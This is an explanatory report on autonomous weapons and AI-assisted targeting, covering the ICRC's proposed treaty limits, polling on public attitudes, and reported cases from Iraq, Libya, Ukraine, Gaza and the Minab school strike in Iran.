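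The two sides partly mean different things by responsibility, because a person can have to answer for an event without being to blame for it. A government can declare that the commander answers for the bus, but a war crimes court will normally require proof of intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and a commander who relied on a well-tested weapon may have shown none of these. The same is true of a pilot who bombs a wedding because of false intelligence, so this gap between responsibility and guilt existed before AI weapons. They would widen it if more of their mistakes were ones that nobody could have foreseen, which are the mistakes a ban on unpredictable weapons is meant to prevent. Fixed limits would also help, because it is much easier to prove that an officer left a weapon active for three hours when the limit was one than to prove that the officer should have foreseen the bus.

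### Precision and dignity

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots could come to follow the laws of war more closely than soldiers do, because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life and doesn't panic or seek revenge. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper in Geneva that autonomy could make strikes more accurate and so protect civilians. If that is right, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could lead to the deaths of some of the people it is meant to protect.

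The ICRC replied in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) that promoters of new weapons often promise greater precision and humanity, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation. This does not refute Arkin, since people aimed many of the weapons that caused the devastation, and nobody knows how the same wars would have gone with older equipment. But his argument applies only to machines that can recognize when someone is surrendering or wounded. It is also not an objection to the rest of the proposal, which would still let armies use more precise autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles.

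The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC says that killing by a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes campaigners who warn that remote weapons reduce people "to data points". Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, told diplomats that unchecked development means accepting a world where "machines can choose who lives and who dies". The reasoning is that a soldier who sees an enemy through the sights can still hold fire, even when the law would allow the shot. When a sensor profile triggers the strike, nobody has considered that particular person or had the chance to show mercy.

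Critics can again point to artillery, whose crews seldom see the people they kill, and add that there is little dignity in being killed by a frightened or vengeful soldier. If machines killed fewer civilians, those who died because the law required human judgement would have a strong complaint. The dignity argument therefore requires accepting that some ways of killing are wrong even when they reduce deaths. Many people believe that about other things, such as torture, but it is a moral premise that no weapons trial can confirm. The ICRC does not need everyone to accept it, because the legal risks are a separate reason for the same ban.

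### Three weapons under the proposed rules

Neither ban would cover a ship's anti-missile gun. Engineers specified what makes it fire, and its target profile describes a small object closing fast on the ship. A missile is military by nature, the gun covers only the area around its ship, and the crew can switch it off. Only the limit on civilians is likely to cause trouble. It would change nothing in the open sea, but near an airport or in a crowded strait, the captain would have to keep the gun out of automatic mode or otherwise make sure that no civilian aircraft could match the profile. A sensible navy already does this, so the treaty would change very little for it.

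A loitering munition that attacks the source of any signal matching an enemy air-defence radar is a harder case. If its makers specified the signals, the user can know what will trigger it. Its target profile does not represent people, although a radar's crew may well die, and a military radar is a lawful target by nature. But many air-defence radars are mounted on lorries, and the enemy may drive one into a town an hour after launch. Under present law, the commander could reason that a small warhead would probably harm few civilians, and could count the value of each strike as part of a wider attack on the enemy's air defences, which the ICRC accepts for a concerted operation. The attack might then be proportionate and lawful. The ICRC's stricter wording would prohibit it because civilians are present. The army would have to confine the munition to empty country, or keep a person in contact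 with it who could call off the attack. If it chose supervision, it would still need the geographical limit, because supervision is required in addition to the other rules. If the radio link were unreliable, the munition would also need a way to destroy or disable itself.

The third weapon is a drone programmed to attack any person it finds in a square kilometre. The proposed treaty would ban it outright, however accurate it is and however closely an operator watches. Existing law already prohibits launching it if civilians may be in the area, because that would be an indiscriminate attack. If the army has good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers are there, the drone's legality depends on how it treats the wounded and those who surrender. A developer might add software that spares anyone with raised hands. A government could then clear the drone for use on an isolated trench line and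 argue that it is no worse than shelling the trench.

The new rules would barely affect the gun and would confine the radar-seeker to emptier places. They would ban the drone outright instead of leaving its use to a judgement about the circumstances. A ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector can examine a target profile but cannot easily reconstruct what a commander believed about who was in a square kilometre. But it also forbids some attacks that might have been lawful. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends largely on how often armies would know who was in the area and report it truthfully.

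### The Martens Clause and public opinion

The ICRC also appeals to the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble to one of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it. Under the clause, custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers. Versions of it appear in Additional Protocol I and in the CCW.

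Lawyers disagree about the force of the Martens Clause. On a modest reading, it is a reminder that the absence of a treaty does not make everything lawful, and a reason to consider ethics when writing new rules. Some campaigners read it as a rule in its own right, under which a weapon that offends the public conscience is illegal even if no treaty mentions it. The ICRC is closer to the modest reading. It calls the clause a link between ethics and law and would repeat it in the preamble to a new treaty. But its submission also states that public conscience reflects the unacceptability of weapons that target people, which is partly a claim about what people think.

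Simple opinion polls support the case for limits. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports a December 2018 survey of 18,795 people, in which 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. India was an exception, with 50% in favour and 37% against, and Israelis split evenly. A second Ipsos poll two years later, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries and found 62% against and 21% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). Stop Killer Robots adds that 66% of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, while only 42% worried about technical failures, which suggests that better technology would not change many of their minds.

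These polls described the weapons in a few words and mentioned neither an enemy nor any advantage. The political scientist Michael Horowitz added such context in an experiment on Americans, and support rose when people read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. In a Duck of Minerva blog post, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he took this to mean that opposition depends on context. Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, objected on the same blog in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that the experiment gave people practical reasons to approve but no moral reasons to refuse. In her view, it measured how far people will set their conscience aside when an expert invites them to.

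Later surveys have found the same sensitivity. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup poll, which Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covered in September 2025. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%. When the question supposed that other countries had built them first, they supported it by 53% to 32%. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

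Answers depend on how a question is worded, even within one poll. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), carried out in March for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked 2,200 US adults whether decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement, and 75% agreed. When it asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no and 29% said yes. The 75% and the 29% add up to 104%, so at least 4% of respondents supported both positions. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February poll of 1,976 US adults, 49% favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment.

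The broadest recent survey gives the ICRC less support. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from one to seven. Respondents in every country gave the lowest rating to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average score was below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defence system on a battlefield, which is milder than a drone hunting people, and the sample did not include Russia or Ukraine. It is unclear whether opinion has softened since the Ipsos polls or whether people were judging a different weapon.

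Opposition to the weapons survives some exposure to the other side's case. The University of Maryland gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning them. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the claim that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties, but between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction is common among Americans, although some attitudes depend on results, above all on whether the weapons protect civilians. In a US survey by Carpenter, described in Good Authority, members of the armed forces and veterans were more opposed than civilians.

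Nobody has settled how many people must object, in how many countries and in answer to what question, before their view becomes a dictate of public conscience. A majority that changes sides when a rival builds the weapon first is a weak basis for calling the weapon already illegal, but a better one for a treaty. The Americans in Gallup's poll shifted at the prospect of others going first, and a treaty that included rivals would remove some of that fear.

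## Reported attacks by weapons that chose their own targets

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters on 25 August 2026 that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026), the AFP article that quoted him, also cited experts who knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. But eleven weeks earlier, New Scientist had reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut without a person choosing the targets.

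These statements are compatible because Gisel was speaking of autonomous weapons in general, including those that attack radars and missiles, while AFP's experts meant only confirmed attacks on people. The Bakhmut report is unconfirmed because its only source is a drone maker. There is better evidence for a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia, which The New York Times had described the day before Gisel spoke, but that drone was probably searching for gas tanks rather than people. The software used in Gaza and Iran proposes targets for people to approve, so its use is not a case of a weapon choosing its own targets.

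### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The best official findings on an automated weapon that killed the wrong people are more than twenty years old and concern Patriot, a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire at the ones classified as threats. In semi-automatic mode a crew member orders each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless somebody stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that it was among the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

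During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 22 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both its crew. In early April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A Patriot radar also wrongly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in the campaign, which is consistent with two allied aircraft and about nine Iraqi missiles.

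The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated and published a summary of its classified report. It judged the system a "substantial success" against missiles. But according to MIT Technology Review, it also found that the "operating protocol was largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system. The United States had deployed 40 batteries and its allies another 22 because they had overestimated Iraq's forces. The crews therefore faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported.

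Besides automation, the board blamed poor systems for telling friend from foe and the lack of any way to combine the Patriot's data with that of other sensors. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

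But people took part in both shootdowns. US Central Command said that the Tornado's identification transponder was faulty and that the Patriot crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the Navy pilot's death followed "approval to fire". So these shouldn't count as attacks in which no person chose the target. The system misidentified the aircraft, and people who had learned to trust it accepted its identification. The shootdowns are good evidence that formal human approval can fail as a safeguard, but weaker evidence that machines were already choosing whom to kill.

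### Why jamming leads armies to autonomy

Patriot has an automatic mode because a ballistic missile leaves its crew very little time to respond. Drone makers automate to reduce reliance on the link between the drone and its operator. A piloted drone sends back video and receives commands, usually by radio. An enemy can cut that link by flooding the right frequencies with noise, and the drone then crashes or flies on without guidance. Radio signals can also reveal the operator's location. Pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to the New York Times report on the Zaporizhzhia strike, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Any link also delays the weapon's response to an operator's command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*.

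Both armies could also avoid radio jamming by steering more of their drones through fibre-optic cables, although a drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches. A more modest use of AI is terminal guidance, in which a drone homes in on a target that the operator has marked. Russian developers describe their Tyuvik drone in this way, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that Ukraine was already flying drones with a Ukrainian company's computer vision in 2024 because they coped better with heavy jamming. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* cites data suggesting that the software can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, so armies would probably want it even without jamming.

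Terminal guidance, which the ICRC does not count as autonomous, is easy to extend to choosing targets. Ukraine said that drones which hit Russian aircraft in 2025 used AI to "find and strike their targets when they lost signal", according to the headline of Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Unless an operator had marked a particular bomber before the signal failed, the software chose which one to hit. The operator may not know at launch whether they or the software will choose the target, because that depends on when the enemy's jamming takes effect.

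Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, says both sides had until then used machine vision on a large scale only for this final stage. Drones that search for targets were still experimental, though not new. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* says that in October 2025 the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov showed the BBC an intercepted Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own.

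### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled much of eastern Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel said the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

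Many news outlets reported that machines might have hunted people on their own for the first time, but the panel's wording does not establish that they did. The panel wrote "or", so piloted drones could have carried out all the attacks. Even a weapon that can work without a link may have had one at the time. The panel also did not report any deaths from an autonomous attack. James Vincent, in a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean casualties among Haftar's forces, but in the panel's text it refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

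Specialists Vincent interviewed disagreed about the passage. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the Kargu-2 could work autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was", and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were hitting the same troops. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's machine-learning software as effective against targets such as vehicles and people, but after the panel's report it denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

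The panel's list of arms that reached the Tripoli government also includes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects. There is little doubt that the Harpy is autonomous, since its maker describes it that way, but it targets radars rather than people. The evidence from Libya therefore supports the broad claim that fighting parties acquire autonomous weapons, but does not establish whether one of those weapons selected and attacked a person.

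### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist published the Bakhmut claim on 10 June 2026, about two years after the supposed event. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), military AI analyst Gerald Mako places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front, cut their communications, searched for targets with their own software, and attacked. They were ordered to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Ars Technica described the attack as a one-time test.

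If this account is accurate, people chose the area, the moment and the order to attack whatever was there, but nobody chose those two soldiers as targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The ICRC wants to ban weapons of this kind outright. The deaths would be an example of the autonomous killing of people, which Guterres and Spoljaric described in August as a line the world was close to crossing.

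The entire account comes from Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and has an obvious interest in portraying them as lethal. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. According to Mako, its official position is that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Drones that have cut their links send back no video, so anyone counting the dead must have relied on another source, such as a second drone overhead or soldiers who arrived later. Such evidence might establish that the two men died, but not whether software had selected them as targets.

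There are also reasons to believe the story. Kokhanovskyy told it at an event the embassy was hosting, even though it is awkward for Ukraine, which has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told Kramer in July that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza adds that the tests were in Russian-occupied Crimea and that nobody had reported deaths from them. Fedorov's remark makes it more plausible that Ukraine ran an earlier test, but it does not confirm what happened near Bakhmut.

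Later writers have often left out the uncertainty. Tom's Hardware wrote that Kokhanovskyy "confirms" the killings, although he is the only source for the claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) presented the deaths as established in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article published just before the Geneva conference, and used them to argue for a treaty. AFP's experts were right not to count the test as confirmed, though readers can easily mistake "no confirmed use" for "no use".

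### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them, a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane, hit a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station but it chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

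The physical evidence is far stronger than at Bakhmut. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, in the wreckage. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. Ukrainian officials said the stored data was unencrypted, so they could see images of the terrain and code indicating what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

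Only some of this evidence bears on who chose the target. The missing antenna makes it very unlikely that anyone was steering by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates also needs no operator, and it does not choose its target. The drone also needed the computer to stay on course by comparing the ground below with stored images, so the computer's presence does not settle the question. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a weaker claim than that AI chose the target of this strike. The strongest evidence is the code, but the public depends on Ukrainian officials for its contents. Meduza also notes that the wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The reporters examined other drones of the same kind.

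Even so, the software was probably picking out an object. The officials gave specific details, outside experts found them credible, and Ukraine had recovered similar wrecks before July. But people also played a large part in the attack. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relayed the view that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", but that is true only of the final stage, because somebody sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officers say that Russia had deliberately used civilian objects, such as fuel pumps, as targets for its trials. If the station served only civilians, the attack was unlawful whether a pilot or a program picked the tank.

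The case is also hard to classify under the ICRC's definition. A person chose the station and the software chose to hit the propane tank, so the classification depends on which one counts as the target. Neither the person nor the software selected the three people who died, since the drone crashed while trying to get past a building. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not have covered this drone, because its target profile described containers. The proposed limits on autonomous weapons that attack objects would have covered it, since a propane tank is not military by nature and there were civilians all around it. The most persuasive recent evidence therefore concerns these limits, which get less attention than the ban.

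### What Anthropic reported about Russian developers

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes a group in Russia that used Anthropic's Claude models to write software for a swarm of small attack drones. The group designed the drones to select targets and detonate without human involvement, and the target classes included "person". It trained a recognition program on footage of the fighting in Ukraine, put Russian equipment on a list of things to spare, and used a point in the Donetsk region for its demonstration strikes. The Guardian reported the case on 12 September.

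In this case the group explicitly intended to let software attack people, whereas in Libya and Zaporizhzhia investigators had to infer what the software was for. But Anthropic did not report an attack. The group had tested its code in simulation and on circuit boards, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts. Anthropic's account does not connect the group with the strike in Zaporizhzhia. The only apparent link is that the group began this work in mid-May 2026, the month in which Ukraine says Russia started testing autonomous drones over the city, and the Molniya is a different type of aircraft.

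Anthropic concluded that the group was a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not part of the Russian state. Of the nine accounts it traced, eight did only ordinary freelance work. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the members said they had money from the defence ministry and from the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that some compare to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers looking for contracts have a reason to exaggerate their connections. If the claim was true, the Russian state was paying for drones that would choose people as targets. Otherwise, a few freelancers had reached hardware tests without state money, which adds to concerns that such weapons will spread.

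### What a wreck cannot show

Investigators at a strike site can establish whether the drone had a camera, an antenna and a computer, but usually not whether a person or the drone chose the target. A drone with these parts might only navigate, follow a target its operator has marked, or search for targets itself. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". If the software survives and investigators can read it, they learn what the drone was able to recognise. To learn what it did on its last flight, they would also need the settings and orders it was given at launch, which the attacker keeps.

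Jamming makes this worse. A piloted drone leaves a video feed and perhaps a log of the operator's commands, while a drone that has lost or cut its link may leave neither, as Mako points out. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what drones on jammed missions saw or targeted, even afterwards. That is too strong if the drone comes down intact with its memory readable, but it is often true of a weapon designed to explode. The army that launched the drones faces the same problem as outside investigators, so a commander may have no way to find out whether last week's drones hit soldiers or farmers.

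The people who have information also have reasons to slant it. Manufacturers gain customers by describing their drones as deadly and independent, but may lose some once the UN takes an interest, as STM's change of tone suggests. Governments that promise human control have reason to deny using weapons that lack it. A drone maker's boast and an army's denial are therefore both weak evidence. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians and in drawing attention to the Western chips inside Russian drones. They may still be telling the truth about Zaporizhzhia, and they let reporters photograph some of the evidence.

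For the same reasons, the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. The record would look much the same whether Bakhmut was a single test or autonomous drones were killing soldiers every week. Most deaths from autonomous drones would look like those from piloted ones, and few people would have both the means and the motive to show otherwise. Most of what is known about the Patriot shootdowns comes from the US military, which could question its own crews and had to explain deaths on its own side. An army whose drone has killed enemy soldiers has much less reason to investigate how the drone chose them, or to publish the answer.

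## AI that proposes targets for people to approve: Gaza and Iran

When software only proposes a target, a person has to approve the attack, and that person can later explain the choice. Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters how they approved such proposals in Gaza, sometimes in about twenty seconds. After a missile hit a girls' school in Iran on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon set out to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike, but it has not published what it learned.

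### From surveillance data to a target list

Before militaries had AI, an analyst would compare photographs of a possible target, read intercepted messages and write up a file, and a planner would rank the target against others on a list. Software now does much of the comparing, writing and ranking. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

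Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The feeds include satellite images and intercepted signals, and the software marks things in them that may be of military interest. A user can then move one of these "detections" into a queue for commanders to consider, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated in a Palantir video. Staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine separate systems, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (spring 2026).

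In late 2024 the military added Claude, Anthropic's language model. A commander could ask the combined system for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* adds that Maven suggests coordinates and weapons, and reportedly assesses whether a strike would be legal.

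People are involved at several points in this process. Someone maintains the database that records what each building is. An analyst accepts or rejects a detection, other staff may check the intelligence behind it, a lawyer may advise, and a commander approves the strike. The commander may never look at the raw evidence, even though a spokesman can truthfully say that humans made the decision. A commander who opens a file marked "naval facility" mostly relies on whoever wrote that label.

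Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 show why people need to check Maven's output. The system recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. These figures are too old to describe the version the United States used over Iran.

### Twenty seconds for each name in Gaza

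Israel was the first to use such systems on a large scale, in Gaza from 2023. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published an investigation of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, in April 2024. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of these systems.

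Lavender listed people, while a companion system called the Gospel proposed buildings. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on militants to look for signs such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The army chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect, and that choice determined the length of the list. At its peak the list held about 37,000 names. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb him there.

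The officers said that in the first weeks of the war they did not have to examine the evidence behind a name. One described spending about twenty seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man, and said the human reviewer added only a stamp of approval. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At five minutes a name, the review would take about a year and a half.

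The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The army had approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some of the people wrongly listed had the same name as a militant, or had a phone that a militant once used. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths from Lavender's errors.

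Even a perfect list would not have protected the families. According to the same officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant during those weeks. Commanders set that limit, and it would have been just as deadly if analysts had compiled the list by hand. AI made a difference by supplying the names of so many junior militants to bomb. The officers said that before the war the army had reserved such strikes on homes for senior commanders, whom analysts could investigate one at a time.

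The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently.

The accounts differ partly on the facts, because a program that scores people on how likely they are to be militants is making a prediction, whatever the army calls it. But both accounts of the review could be true, since an army can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure to find more targets, spend twenty seconds on it. Logs of how long each officer had a file open would help settle this, but the military has not published any. The officers are more credible because they described their own conduct unfavourably, but six people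 cannot establish how every unit worked, and their account of the first weeks may not describe later stages of the war.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026). General Michael Kurilla, who ran US Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with room for more.

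Accounts differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes AI tools that summarised intelligence, helped to prioritise targets and put together strike packages. Ranking a target that analysts had already found is a much smaller role than finding one, and published reports do not show how many of the roughly 1,000 targets fall into each group.

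The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. No published evidence contradicts either of them on who gave final approval. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that armies are using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and a person approving a longer list has more to check.

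### The school in Minab

The first day's targets included the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts more than 168 dead, most of them children, according to *Killerroboter* (2026), an article in the Swiss weekly WOZ. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

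The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Walls and separate entrances had since cut it off from the base, and satellite images had shown a playground and sports markings for years, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database. The Decoder explains that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

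The same sequence of events could have happened without AI. A planner working from paper files in 2005 could have bombed the school for the same reason, and the outdated entry had gone uncorrected through years of unhurried human review. Old data already looked like a sufficient explanation when The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame, and when Lyngaas wrote in the spring that AI's role was unclear.

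In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the inquiry said it had found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as the outdated intelligence and the wrong classification. This is the best evidence so far that AI contributed, though it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished document. It also doesn't establish what the software did. Maven may have proposed the site, moved it up a list, or only passed along an entry that planners would have used anyway. The campaign's speed may have mattered more than any of these, by leaving less time for someone to look at a recent picture.

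Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Presumably it did not do this well, or at all, in February. The changes suggest that the Pentagon sees too little automated checking as part of the problem. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a flag helps only if an analyst acts on it.

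The Pentagon has been slow to account for the strike. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (OPB, 2026) reported that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation by 11 March. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official told CNN that the later delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026), and also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In early July, AP (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali, 2026).

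In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold back the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays that account. In late November, WOZ reported that the findings were still unpublished.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

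On 18 September 2026 CNN revealed that an AI error had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that it was wrong.

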